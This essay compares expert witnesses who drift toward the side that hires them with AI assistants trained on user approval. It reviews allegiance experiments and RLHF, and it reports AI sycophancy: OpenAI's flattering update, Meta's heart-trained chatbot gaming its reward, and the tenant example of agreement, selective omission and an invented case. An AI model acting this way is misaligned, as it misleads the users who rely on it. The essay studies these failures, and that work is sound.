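# Does training AI assistants for user approval make them act like partisan expert witnesses?

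## Retained experts, assistants trained on approval, and the argument that links them

An expert witness is someone a court allows to give opinions as evidence because of their specialised knowledge. In American lawsuits each side finds and pays its own experts, and critics have complained for more than a century that the experts' opinions tend to suit whoever is paying. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained partly on people's ratings of their answers, and they sometimes agree with users who are wrong. The two problems look alike because in both, an adviser's success depends on pleasing someone who may have a stake in the answer. If the similarity is real, research on expert witnesses could help explain how AI assistants go wrong, and courts' safeguards could suggest ways to train and check them.

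### Expert witnesses and the people who pay them

Most witnesses at a trial are lay witnesses, who testify to things they saw or heard. Courts limit the opinions of these witnesses to everyday reasoning. The official notes in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2023) give an example from a Tennessee case: a lay witness with some experience may testify that a substance looked like blood, but only an expert may testify that bruising around the eyes points to a skull injury. PLI, an American provider of legal training, explains in its guide that an expert need not have seen any of the events.

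Courts allow such opinions because judges and jurors often cannot interpret the evidence without help. A jury may learn nothing from looking at an X-ray, for example. Experts include physicians and architects, but also bankers or landowners who testify about what a piece of land is worth. Some experts give no opinion on the case and only explain a principle, such as how blood clots, which the jurors then apply themselves.

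Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert must show the judge that the testimony will probably help, that it rests on sufficient facts, and that the expert has used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a reference work for judges, describes the judge as a gatekeeper. An opinion can pass this reliability test and still be wrong, so a judge may admit two experts who contradict each other and leave the jury to choose between them.

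An expert whom one party hires and pays is a *retained expert*. *A scientist’s take on scientific evidence in the courtroom* sets out what is awkward about the arrangement: the parties are fighting over the outcome, so the experts they recruit have commitments that may conflict with the truth. Yet the law, and the professions that train these experts, generally presume that they will be impartial whichever side hired them, according to *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*

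*Hired gun* is an insult for an expert whose opinion serves whoever is paying, and it implies that the expert knowingly sells a conclusion. *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that testimony can also favour the client without such a deal. An expert may unconsciously shade testimony to be a good team member, or a lawyer may pick an expert whose fringe views already suit the client.

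Retained experts tend to reach judgments that favour the side that hired them, which is usually called *adversarial allegiance*. Whether the job changed the expert's opinion matters for what follows. A lawyer who telephones ten engineers and hires the only one who thinks a bridge was sound has changed nobody's mind, and this is a *selection effect*. If an engineer with no settled view takes the job and then comes to think the bridge was sound because of who is paying, that is *drift*, though a jury would hear the same testimony in both cases.

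### How approval enters an assistant's training

An assistant starts out as a *base model*, a language model trained only to predict text. A base model can continue almost any document, but it may respond to a question with more questions instead of answering it, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from.

The next steps are best documented for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with OpenAI's base model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to a sample of prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a *reward model*, which predicts which answers people prefer. It gives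 each answer a score, and the difference between two scores is the predicted log odds that a contractor would choose the higher-scoring answer, so a gap of two points means a chance of about 88%.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The assistant wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the version that had learned by imitation. The roughly 31,000 prompts for this stage had no human labels. The reward model's scores were used in place of the contractors' judgments, so a bias in the contractors' earlier choices could pass through those scores into the assistant.

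The training worked very well, judged by the contractors' preferences. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when the two models were the same size. They even preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-3. But the training rewarded answers the contractors preferred, so truth counted only as far as they noticed it and cared about it. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training, and asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

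Developers have since changed this method. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in production, companies repeat the cycle many times, and another language model can replace the human judge. Much of the reward now has little to do with anyone's approval. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) covers two such sources of reward. One is mathematics and coding tasks, where a program can check the answer, and the other is rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model scores one by one. Developers still use human choices as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks, although the company's stated goal for this phase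 is behaviour that fits a written constitution.

*Approval training* is any training that rewards a model for answers people rate highly or choose over others. A *grader* is the person, model or automatic test that scores the answers. A current assistant has had many graders, and only some of them measure approval.

### Whose approval it is

*Annotator feedback* comes from people paid to compare answers, usually to questions they did not ask. *User feedback* comes from the person the assistant is answering, through a thumbs-up, a heart, or some other signal of satisfaction. InstructGPT's contractors gave annotator feedback. They read a stranger's prompt, guessed what the stranger wanted, and followed OpenAI's written instructions on what makes an answer good. A user who asks about their own quarrel has a strong stake in who was right, while an annotator reading about it has none.

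Meta has trained a chatbot on approval from both users and annotators. Users can attach a heart to a message, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts, then combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts drew 28% more of them. Its tone became more cheerful, and it began saying goodbye for no reason, because users often give hearts to friendly farewells. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.72%. While users' approval rose, the version's helpfulness score, which came from a reward model Meta had trained on annotators' preferences, fell by 16%. Part of that fall occurred because training for hearts competes with training for helpfulness.

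OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

The line between the two kinds of feedback is not always clear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares three public collections of human choices. For HH-RLHF, crowd workers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. For Chatbot Arena, visitors to an open website voted on answers to their own questions. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries compared answers as part of a project about differing values.

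The researchers measured how much more often the more validating answer in a pair won than the less validating one. Over all claims, the margin was 10.6 points for the crowd workers and 8.6 for the Arena visitors, so both groups favored validating answers. But on moral or interpersonal claims that were plainly unsound, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and slightly negative in Community Alignment. The collections also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers, so these figures do not isolate the effect of who was judging.

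### A tenant's question, answered three ways

Suppose a landlord has kept $600 of a tenant's deposit because her dog scratched a door. His itemised list of deductions reached her two weeks after she moved out. She tells an AI assistant that scratches are normal wear and tear, and asks it to confirm that he has to return the money.

Suppose also that local law lets landlords deduct for damage but not for ordinary wear, and that courts treat scratches from pets as damage. Suppose too that a landlord who sends no itemised list within thirty days loses the right to deduct anything. A good answer would tell the tenant that she is probably wrong about the scratches, and might add that she can still dispute the amount.

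One bad answer is "Yes, you're right. Scratches are normal wear and tear, and he owes you the $600." This is *sycophancy*, which means endorsing a user's claim, wish or self-assessment when the facts call for correction or doubt. An assistant that agrees with a tenant who is right has done nothing wrong, which is why Bhattacharjee and colleagues define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement. However, in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found no settled definition in AI research. They also trace the word to ancient Athens, where it had a legal meaning long before it meant flattery. A sycophant was someone who used false accusations for personal gain.

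Another assistant might write: "Landlords cannot charge for ordinary wear, and a landlord who misses the thirty-day deadline for an itemised list cannot deduct anything. You could write to him and ask for the money back." Every statement in this answer is true, but it leaves out the rule about pets and the fact that the landlord met the deadline. This is *selective evidence*, meaning true statements that support one side because the contrary facts are missing. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) treats this as the relevant risk when language models work in legal roles, and separates it from mere agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead classify omission as sycophancy. A separate name is useful in practice because a fact-checker could go through the tenant's second answer line by line and find no error.

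The third answer cites a case that does not exist: "The appeal court settled this in *Harlow v. Denby*, which held that shallow scratches from a pet are ordinary wear." This is *advocacy-style fabrication*, which is invented or distorted evidence that supports a position the assistant is defending. A fictitious case that hurt the tenant's position would be an ordinary error, since language models also invent things when they aren't defending a position.

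### The argument in four premises

The comparison between experts and assistants comes down to four claims:

1. Experts shift their judgments toward the side that hires them.
2. Approval training puts similar pressure on assistants.
3. The pressure produces slanted or invented evidence as well as agreement.
4. Safeguards that work on experts point to fixes for assistants.

This is an argument from analogy, and one part of it can be wrong even if the others are right. Research on expert witnesses can describe a known pattern and suggest where to look for it in language models, but findings about psychologists in a courtroom don't measure anything about those models.

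The claim about experts requires drift, meaning that their opinions move toward the side that hired them. Selection alone isn't enough, because an assistant isn't chosen for already agreeing with the user. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes two ways drift could happen: the expert begins to feel part of a team, or unconsciously stresses evidence that fits the client's position and neglects the rest. Studies of real cases can show that experts' opinions match the hiring side's position, but not why. Experts who did not choose their side provide better evidence. *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* reports an experiment in which psychologists and psychiatrists scored the same offenders' files with different beliefs about who had hired them.

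The argument needs further premises to get from experts to assistants. Graders must favour answers that take the user's side even when the user is wrong, and training must carry that preference into the assistant. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a formal account of this process. Training on approval must also make the assistant more agreeable than the base model, which may already agree with users because people so often flatter and agree with one another in writing. The word "similar" needs defending too, because a retained expert knows which side is paying, while an assistant trained on annotators' ratings learned from people with no side in the dispute and only later meets users who have one. The premise is easier to defend when the ratings come from users.

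Slanted or invented evidence is partisan only if it favors the person asking. One way to test this is to have the landlord ask about the same door, dog and list. If the assistant now dwells on the rule about pets and leaves out that the tenant can dispute the amount, its omissions favor whoever asks. If it leaves out the same facts for both, it is careless or ignorant, but not partisan. The same test works for invented cases. On tasks where the answer should contain only what was in the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%, so training on human preferences can go along with less invention overall. That doesn't settle the matter, because the premise is that approval training tilts omissions and inventions toward the user, which could happen even if the total falls.

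The comparison supports borrowing a safeguard from the courts only if the safeguard works on experts, which its use in court does not prove, and if the reason it works has a counterpart in an assistant. An expert who does not know which side is paying has no side to lean toward, and a grader could similarly be kept from seeing what the user hopes to hear. A penalty for lying under oath works, if it works, because the expert fears it, and it is much less obvious what would correspond to that fear in a language model. A borrowed safeguard might also help where the comparison is wrong. For example, hiding the user's opinion from graders could improve their judgment even if assistants agree with users for reasons unrelated to how experts behave.

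## Evidence that experts move toward the side that hires them

An expert's testimony may favor the client because the lawyers selected an expert who already agreed with them, because the expert's judgment drifted toward the client's side after they were hired, or because the expert was deliberately biased. The comparison with AI assistants depends on drift, so studies need to show that being hired by one side shifts experts' judgments, and to rule out selection and deliberate bias as explanations.

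Much of the research concerns American cases in which a state seeks to confine a sex offender in a hospital after his prison sentence ends. About twenty states have laws that allow this if the offender still seems dangerous. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* recounts the best-known case, in which Kansas moved to keep Leroy Hendricks confined after he had served ten years for molesting two boys. Hendricks lost in the Supreme Court by five votes to four. Courts in these cases rely on psychologists and psychiatrists, who score the offender on standard instruments. When the state and the defence each hire an expert, researchers can compare the two experts' scores for the same man.

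One of these instruments is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R. The evaluator scores a person 0, 1 or 2 on each of twenty traits and behaviours, so totals run from 0 to 40. A total of 30 or more is the usual threshold for calling someone a psychopath.

### What court records leave open

In real cases, experts' scores differ in the direction that favours the side that hired them. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024), a master's thesis, reviews several studies of such cases. In 23 trials in Texas, prosecution experts gave higher PCL-R scores than defence experts. The two sides' averages were about one standard deviation apart (d = 1.03), where the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. In Canada, Adams and Jung collected 261 sentencing decisions in sexual assault cases and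 compared the experts' risk scores with their own. Prosecution experts tended to score offenders higher than Adams and Jung did. Defence experts tended to score them lower, but there were too few defence experts to support a conclusion.

None of this shows how the gaps arose, because different causes could produce the same court record. Suppose ten psychologists, left to themselves, would give an offender scores ranging from 20 to 29. If the prosecutor finds and calls the one who gives 28, and the defence lawyer calls the one who gives 21, the record shows a seven-point gap even though nobody has changed their mind. The same gap would appear if two psychologists would both have given 24, but after being hired one came to believe the score should be 28 and the other 21. It would also appear if both still believed 24 was right but reported 28 and 21.

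Lawyers can also filter opinions after hiring experts. Tess Neal points out in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* that a lawyer may call only the experts whose findings are favourable. Experts with unfavourable findings may then never appear in the record.

*When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2012) compared opposing experts' PCL-R scores with scores from independent raters. A comparison like this can identify experts whose scores are inaccurate, but it can't distinguish an expert who moved toward the hiring side from one who already scored everyone that way before being hired.

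Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning experts to sides, so that neither lawyers nor experts choose. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, argue that only a true experiment can separate selection from an effect of being hired, and they had already run one by then.

### A staged consultation with practising experts

For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who did not know the work was an experiment, to score case files. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers emailed invitations offering free training in two risk instruments and continuing education credit. In return, participants would come back a few weeks later to score files for another state's justice system, at $100 a file. The two-day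 training drew 118 people from 15 states, and 108 of them returned to do the scoring.

On their return, the experts met for about fifteen minutes with a retired lawyer turned professor who was part of the deception. He told a randomly chosen half of them that he worked for the defence and the other half that he worked for the prosecution. His remarks leaned mildly toward the side he claimed to represent. For example, according to the Association for Psychological Science, he might tell the defence group that "not every sex offender really poses a high risk of reoffending". He also hinted that more paid work might follow.

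The experts then scored three or four offenders each. They read the same files whichever side they thought they were on. The files came from real cases and contained arrest and court documents, statements from victims and witnesses, prison disciplinary records and earlier psychological evaluations. The researchers added a fictional interview transcript based on each offender's records. They discarded the data from four participants who guessed that the consultation was fake. The final analysis covered 99 experts, about half on each side.

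Each expert used the PCL-R and a second instrument, the Static-99R, which estimates how likely a man is to commit another sexual offence. The Static-99R consists mostly of facts that an evaluator can look up, such as the offender's age and number of earlier sexual offences. The PCL-R requires more judgment, such as deciding whether someone is glib or superficially charming.

Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution gave higher scores. Short lists effect sizes (d) of 0.55 to 0.85 for the significant differences on the PCL-R, and 0.14 to 0.42 on the Static-99R. At a d of 0.85, if the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

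The average gap on the PCL-R was about three points out of 40 on each of the three main cases, according to Pacific Standard. If a three-point gap produced the d of 0.85, scores from experts on the same side had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. A three-point difference could move an offender from 28 to 31, across the usual threshold.

The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, to imitate the contests juries see. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher. Boccaccini estimates that ordinary disagreement would produce a gap that large in that direction in fewer than 3% of pairs. In 18 to 20% of pairs, the prosecution expert's Static-99R score was higher by a comparable margin, more than two standard errors.

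Short describes the Static-99R results as not statistically significant, but the blog post *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) reports a significant difference in one case out of four. The blog post is probably right. With about fifty experts on each side and a d of 0.42, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the side made no difference (p ≈ .04), and researchers usually call a result significant when that chance is below 5%. Either way, the effect was weaker on the Static-99R, the instrument that left less room for judgment.

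Selection cannot explain the gap, because the researchers assigned experts to sides at random and those who dropped out did so before they met the lawyer. The gap was also unrelated to the experts' experience, specialty or attitudes toward sex offenders. The researchers varied the side together with the short speech that went with it.

Every expert in the experiment received the same fee whatever scores they gave, so it did not test what happens when pay depends on the opinion. Money could still have influenced the experts, because the hint of future work gave both groups a reason to please the lawyer. Nobody knows how large the effect would have been without that hint.

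The experiment also had no group working for a neutral party such as a court. It can therefore establish that the two sides' experts diverged, but not whether the prosecution's experts moved up, the defence's experts moved down, or both.

Deliberate bias is harder to exclude than selection. An expert hoping for another $400 day could have knowingly nudged the scores, most easily on the PCL-R, where nobody can look up the right answer. The larger effect on that instrument is therefore as consistent with dishonesty as with drift. But the experts were under little pressure, having had only one short meeting with a stranger and a vague prospect of more work. In follow-up surveys, Murrie and Boccaccini found that the experts knew about allegiance in general but often did not think themselves vulnerable to it, though people who had knowingly shaded their scores might give the same answer. Drift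 seems the better explanation for most of the experts, but the evidence for that is less direct than the evidence against selection.

Short argues that the effect is notable because the set-up was weaker than a real case, where experts spend much longer with the lawyer and the two sides' experts often see different information. But real cases also involve cross-examination, which should restrain some experts. The difference between the experiment's 0.85 and the 1.03 from the Texas trials is a poor measure of the effect of selection, because the offenders, the files and the spread of scores all differed.

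Repeating the experiment on practising experts would help. Boccaccini doubts his group could do it, because forensic psychologists now have good reason to distrust an invitation from them, even an honest one.

### Experts who choose their side

Selection may still matter in real courts, even though drift occurs under random assignment. To look for selection, Neal studied whether forensic psychologists' views on the death penalty affected whom they would work for. She posted surveys to 962 of them and analysed answers from 206 who practised where the death penalty existed. The survey measured their support for the death penalty on a scale from 1 to 9 and asked whether they would evaluate a defendant in a capital case (one where the death penalty is possible) for the prosecution, for the defence, or for the court.

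Eighteen of the 206 psychologists would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would work for the prosecution but not the defence. The eighteen had an average score of 2.0 for support of the death penalty, against 3.3 among the 140 who would work for anyone. With each additional point of support, the odds that a psychologist would accept all three kinds of client rather than refuse only the prosecution more than tripled. Another 42 would take no capital cases, and they were also more opposed to the death penalty than those who would.

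So some experts sort themselves by attitude before any lawyer influences them, though they were a minority here, since 68% would work for any side. The survey measured only stated willingness, and experts may behave differently when a lawyer actually calls. It also didn't cover how lawyers choose experts. Lawyers who shop around for a favorable opinion could produce a lot of partisan testimony even if almost every expert would work for any side.

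Selection can also depend on the evidence in a particular case, as McAuliff and Arter found in a 2016 experiment with 100 experts on witness suggestibility, or how easily questioning can distort what a witness reports. Each expert read a police interview with a five-year-old girl in a simulated sexual abuse case. The researchers randomly varied whether the prosecution or the defence asked for the expert's help. They also varied whether the interview was reasonably well conducted or highly suggestive, with the sort of questioning that makes young children less accurate.

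Most of the experts were very willing to testify, but those approached by the prosecution were more willing when the interview was sound, and those approached by the defence were more willing when it was suggestive. This is understandable, because an expert who thinks an interview was fine has little to offer a lawyer who wants to attack it. But in a real case, the experts who testify would therefore tend to be those whose opinions help the client.

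### What experts stress and what they conclude

McAuliff and Arter's experiment also tested for drift. It measured the content of the experts' testimony separately from their own evaluation of the child's accuracy and the interview's quality. The scores in the staged consultation had combined the two. To measure content, the researchers had the experts list the points about the interview and the child's memory that they would focus on in court, then counted how many favoured each side.

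McAuliff and Arter found allegiance to the hiring side with the sound interview but not with the suggestive one. They wrote that it influenced experts "only when the evidence did not contain egregious errors". Summaries of the study differ on this point. The title of Palo Alto University's summary, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, reverses the finding, although the same page quotes long passages from the paper that give it correctly.

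When the interview was sound, prosecution experts listed more points that helped the prosecution, both in number and as a share of their lists. Defence experts gave a larger share of their lists to points that helped the defence. Raters who did not know which side had approached each expert noticed the slant. When the interview was suggestive, experts on both sides concentrated on its faults.

Overall, the experts said more that helped the defence, whichever side had approached them. McAuliff and Arter attribute this to a general tendency to notice bad things more than good ones. A single leading question can spoil an interview, and some experts will call an interview good only if it is nearly flawless. This tendency may explain why allegiance had so little effect on what experts said about the suggestive interview, whose faults were obvious enough that even the prosecution's experts dwelt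 on them.

The side that approached the experts did not, however, significantly affect their evaluations. They rated the child as less accurate and the interview as worse when the interview was suggestive, as they should have. An expert could therefore hold the same view of the interview as a colleague on the other side and still plan noticeably different testimony. A jury that hears only the testimony would have trouble spotting that the expert had selected evidence without changing their conclusion.

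It is debatable whether this counts as drift. McAuliff and Arter favour the explanation that experts look for evidence to confirm a hypothesis, and adopt the client's hypothesis without anyone asking them to. But the experts were describing what they would focus on if called to testify. Some may have thought that a prosecution expert's job is to explain the prosecution's points, and not changed their own view of the evidence.

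The finding about clear and unclear evidence is easier to interpret. Flagrantly bad interviews and perfect ones are both less common than middling ones, so experts will mostly see evidence that is unclear enough for allegiance to affect their judgment. McAuliff and Arter conclude that allegiance is probably more common than people had thought.

Jana Otzipka and Renate Volbert ran a similar test in Germany for *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (2026). Their 159 participants were psychologists and psychology students who had passed a test on how German experts assess a witness's credibility. Each participant first received a letter and the summary of a phone call from one of three clients: the defence, the court, or a lawyer for the alleged victim. (In Germany, victims of serious crimes can join the prosecution with their own lawyer.) The court's letter mentioned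 evidence on both sides, while the other two presented their own side. Everyone then read the same deliberately ambiguous file about an allegation of child sexual abuse.

The participants rated the allegation's credibility from 0 to 100. Among those who used the standard German method, the average ratings followed the order that allegiance predicts: 27.6 for participants working for the victim's lawyer, 24.2 for the court and 21.5 for the defence. Across the whole sample, however, the client's effect on the ratings was not significant (p = .060).

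Participants also named the evidence they had found most compelling. Otzipka and Volbert scored each item –1 if it helped the defence, +1 if it helped the alleged victim's side and 0 if it was neutral, then averaged each person's scores. On this measure, the client did make a significant difference (p = .047). The defence's experts scored an average of 0.19 points closer to the defence's end of the scale than the experts for the alleged victim's lawyer.

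The experiment doesn't clearly show that hiring changes what experts stress but not what they conclude. The client accounted for about 3.6% of the variation in the credibility ratings, once the method was taken into account, and 3.9% in the choice of evidence. These effects are nearly the same size, but only the one on the choice of evidence was significant at the .05 level. A somewhat larger sample might have made both significant, and another sample of the same size might have made neither significant. Otzipka and Volbert had wanted at least 206 participants but could not find enough people with the necessary knowledge.

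Unlike the staged consultation, the German experiment included a neutral client, the court. But it doesn't show which side's experts moved, because the court's experts did not differ significantly from either of the other groups in the evidence they stressed. All the groups leaned toward the defence, since German experts must rule out lying and false memory before they accept an allegation.

### An effect that does not always appear

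Other researchers have tried to produce allegiance in students, with mixed success. In *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations Is Not Eliminated by Falsification Instructions* (2020), Sauerland and colleagues had students play the expert in a case where a father was suspected of abusing his daughter. Each student received the case file and a letter of appointment from the defence or the prosecution, which stressed whatever supported that side. In all three experiments, with 143, 139 and 123 students, those working for the defence found the accusation less reliable than those working for the prosecution did.

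In *The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims' statements* (2023), Arbiyah and colleagues then gave the same case file and very similar letters to 205 law and criminology students. The letter had no detectable influence on how the students assessed the case (p = .92). The sample was large enough that a comparison of the two partisan groups would have had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.47, the size they took from Sauerland's work.

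Arbiyah and colleagues offer several explanations. They ran their experiment online, which Sauerland's team had not done, and 47% of participants dropped out. Many of those who finished could not say which side had hired them, and the researchers had to exclude them. The rest tended to give ratings near the middle of the scale, as people do when they aren't very interested. Students who only skim the letter are unlikely to feel that either side has hired them. Arbiyah and colleagues also wonder whether students in Belgium and the Netherlands are less inclined to take sides, because judges there lead the inquiry and the parties compete less. This explanation is less convincing, since Sauerland's group was also based in the Netherlands.

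A more general problem is that the letters argue the client's case as well as naming the client, so a student who agreed may have been persuaded by the arguments, and a newspaper article might have been just as persuasive. Short's own experiment has this problem more severely. She gave 82 students the transcript of a police interrogation. Some also read emails between a defence or prosecution lawyer and an expert, then a report in which the expert sided with that lawyer. Students who saw the defence's material put the chance of guilt at 44%, compared with 66% for those who saw the prosecution's and 65% for those who read only the transcript. But nobody had hired these students, and they had just read an expert's conclusion, so the experiment comes closer to measuring how expert testimony affects a juror than how being hired affects an expert.

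This objection applies less to the staged consultation, because the lawyer's remarks were general and brief, and the experts had thick files to read and a scoring manual to apply. The experts were also experienced professionals who thought the work was real. For these reasons, the consultation deserves more weight than the student experiments, whatever their results. But it is a single experiment on one kind of judgment, so the first premise is well supported for experts who score ambiguous material by judgment, and less well supported for experts in general.

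### Instructions that failed to help

Researchers have tried several ways of making experts look for evidence on the opposing side, with very little success. This should have helped if experts drift toward their client because they look mainly for evidence on the client's side.

Sauerland and colleagues asked some students to list points for and against the reliability of the statements, and in another experiment gave students three possible scenarios to consider. Neither instruction removed the bias. The students had received these instructions after reading the file, when they might already have made up their minds, so Arbiyah and colleagues instructed theirs beforehand. They asked the students to consider, as they read, both the possibility that the abuse had happened and the possibility that someone had led the girl to believe it had. This made no significant difference either, but the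 letters had not created any bias for the instruction to correct.

When Arbiyah and colleagues pooled their two experiments, they found that students who had considered the scenarios rated the suspect's guilt slightly lower, at 41 out of 100 compared with 45. This was the only one of several measures that changed. A general increase in doubt about guilt also does not necessarily reduce partisanship, because it may make a prosecution expert fairer but a defence expert more partisan.

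Otzipka and Volbert tested a more elaborate procedure, the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer devised for intelligence analysts. Participants built a table with a column for each of three hypotheses: the abuse happened, the child was lying, or someone had influenced her account. Each row held a piece of evidence, which they marked as consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it, or neutral. They then deleted any evidence that had the same mark in every column, since it could not help them choose. They were to favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if another had more evidence for it.

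The procedure had no significant effect on the credibility ratings or on which evidence people stressed. Defence experts who used it were the most one-sided group, averaging –0.94 in their choice of evidence, against –0.80 for defence experts who did not, though this difference could be chance. The comparison was demanding because the other participants had been reminded that German courts require experts to consider alternative hypotheses. The experiment therefore tested whether a table works better than a simple reminder to do the same thing.

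A biased expert could follow every step and stay biased, because the procedure has no rule for what counts as a separate piece of evidence or how much weight each piece should get. An expert who has noticed five problems with the child's account and one point in its favour will enter six rows, and the total will reflect that slanted selection.

Short tested whether a reminder of duty would help. Before giving their verdicts, some students who had read the defence's material also read a summary of an Ontario rule that requires experts to be fair, objective and non-partisan. They rated the chance of guilt at 45%, compared with 42% for students without the reminder. But with only 38 students, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of d = 0.83 or larger, so it would have missed a modest benefit. Unlike real experts, the students also faced no consequences for ignoring the rule.

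### Why experts see the bias in others

After the staged consultation, Murrie and Boccaccini sent the experts their scores to compare with the others'. The experts accepted that allegiance existed but attributed it to other experts. Those in the public sector suspected private practitioners, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected veterans. "Basically everybody thought it was somebody who was unlike them," Murrie told Pacific Standard. Experience had made no difference to the size of the gap, so those who blamed either newcomers or veterans were wrong.

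People think they are less vulnerable to bias than their colleagues are, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. This is partly because they judge themselves and others on different evidence. An expert can look at a colleague's record and notice that the opinions always suit the client, but experts tend to judge their own bias by examining how they reached an opinion. They find reasons drawn from the file, which may all be good ones. If being hired affected which parts of the file they noticed, the reasoning that followed would still not feel biased.

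In the German experiment, participants working for the defence found the case easier to evaluate than those working for the court, who had received a letter setting out the evidence on both sides. Otzipka and Volbert had not predicted this, so the result needs replicating. If a one-sided briefing does make an ambiguous case seem clear, an expert could take the resulting confidence as a sign that the evidence was strong.

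Experts also lack the comparison that would reveal their own bias. The three-point gap in the staged consultation was visible only because about fifty people scored the same files for each side. An individual expert who gives an offender 29 never learns what score they would have given if the other side had hired them. Even a long record of opinions favouring one side gives the expert only weak evidence of bias, because that side's lawyers may bring better cases.

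Professional training may not help with this. Neal describes earlier research in which she and Stanley Brodsky found that psychologists who were more thoroughly socialised into forensic work believed more strongly in their own ability to be objective. She and Brodsky also collected 25 methods that forensic psychologists use against bias, and the psychologists trusted some that research had found ineffective.

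The blind spot may also be one reason the instructions failed. Experts who believe they are already objective will see no reason to change when told to be objective. Measures that don't rely on experts noticing their own bias, such as concealing which side is paying, at least avoid this problem.

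## How rewarding approval shifts an assistant's answers

Training an assistant by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, follows a formula, whereas psychologists have none for how far being hired by one side will shift an expert's judgment. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia use the training formula to work out when rewarding people's preferences makes a model agree more often with false beliefs. They find that agreement can rise or fall, depending on which answers earn more reward.

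In one test prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and says they think it can. This is false, and the assistant can either agree with the user or correct them. The formula gives the share of answers that will do each after training.

### How people's choices become rewards

For a single prompt, let r(y) be the reward that the reward model gives to an answer y. As with InstructGPT, the difference between two answers' rewards is the predicted log odds that a person picks the higher-scoring one. This is called the Bradley–Terry model. If people pick an agreeing answer over a correction 73% of the time, the odds are about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the agreeing answer's reward is about one unit higher.

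Only people's choices in mixed pairs, where one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, can show whether agreeing answers as a group deserve more reward than corrections. Choices between two agreeing answers can show other differences, such as which is clearer or kinder. Shapira and colleagues take every mixed pair, convert the share of people who would pick the agreeing answer into log odds, and average the results, giving more weight to answers the model writes more often. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model has learned them perfectly, this average equals the mean reward for agreeing answers minus the mean reward for corrections. When it is positive, the reward has a tilt toward agreement.

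The reward doesn't necessarily favor agreement just because people choose it more often than correction. Suppose that for nine-tenths of agreeing answers, people choose the answer over any correction 60% of the time, but for the remaining tenth they do so only 1% of the time, perhaps because those answers recommend something dangerous. People then choose agreement in 54% of pairs that contain one answer of each kind. But near-unanimous rejections weigh heavily in log odds, so the average log odds of choosing agreement are about –0.09, and the reward leans slightly toward correction.

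Real choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. If most people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Even when the fit is imperfect, the learned rewards will still favour agreement if people's choices tilt strongly enough that way. For example, if all the relevant percentages lie between 10 and 90 and the reward model's predictions are off by 3 percentage points on average, the gap in mean reward can fall short of the average log odds by at most a third of a unit. With an average error of 9 points, the shortfall could reach a whole unit. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which people's choices tilt toward agreement by 0.32, yet the learned rewards favour correction by 0.07.

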